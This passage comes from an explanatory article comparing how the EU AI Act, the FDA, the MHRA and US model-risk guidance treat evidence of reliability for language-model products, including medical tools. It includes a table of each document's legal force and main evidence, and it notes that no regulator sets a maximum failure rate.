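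Neither article sets a number or explains how to sample free text. That detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The standards have taken longer than planned, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the duties. Until they are available, a provider has to justify its own choice of tests.

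The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change control plans. For systems that keep learning after launch, changes that the provider described in its first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

In 2025, Prof. Valmed, a German language-model tool that helps doctors with clinical decisions, received a CE mark under European medical-device law, which is separate from the AI Act. The mark indicates that a product meets EU requirements.

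### Rates, scores, processes and monitoring

The documents differ in what a developer would have to produce.

| Document or decision | Legal force | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | None | Benchmark scores, then clinical confirmation and monitoring |
| UpDoc clearance, 2025 | Binding decision on one device | Equivalence to a device already on the market |
| FDA guidance on change control plans, 2025 | Guidance on a route set out in law | A process for testing changes agreed in advance |
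| MHRA AI Airlock reports, 2026 | None | No standard, but evidence tied to intended purpose |
| US model-risk guidance, 2026 | Guidance | Nothing for generative AI |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Binding from December 2027 | A risk process, plus metrics and thresholds that the provider chooses |

None of these regulators sets a maximum failure rate for a language-model product, just as the UN's driving rules don't require a set number of test miles. A single limit would suit few products, because one wrong answer in 1,000 could be acceptable from a refund agent but not from a device that advises on strokes. Before launch, a regulator can also check processes and benchmark scores more easily than a failure rate.

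The EU's probabilistic thresholds come closest to a failure rate, but a provider that meets its threshold on questions it wrote itself has not established an upper limit on how often the system fails in real use.
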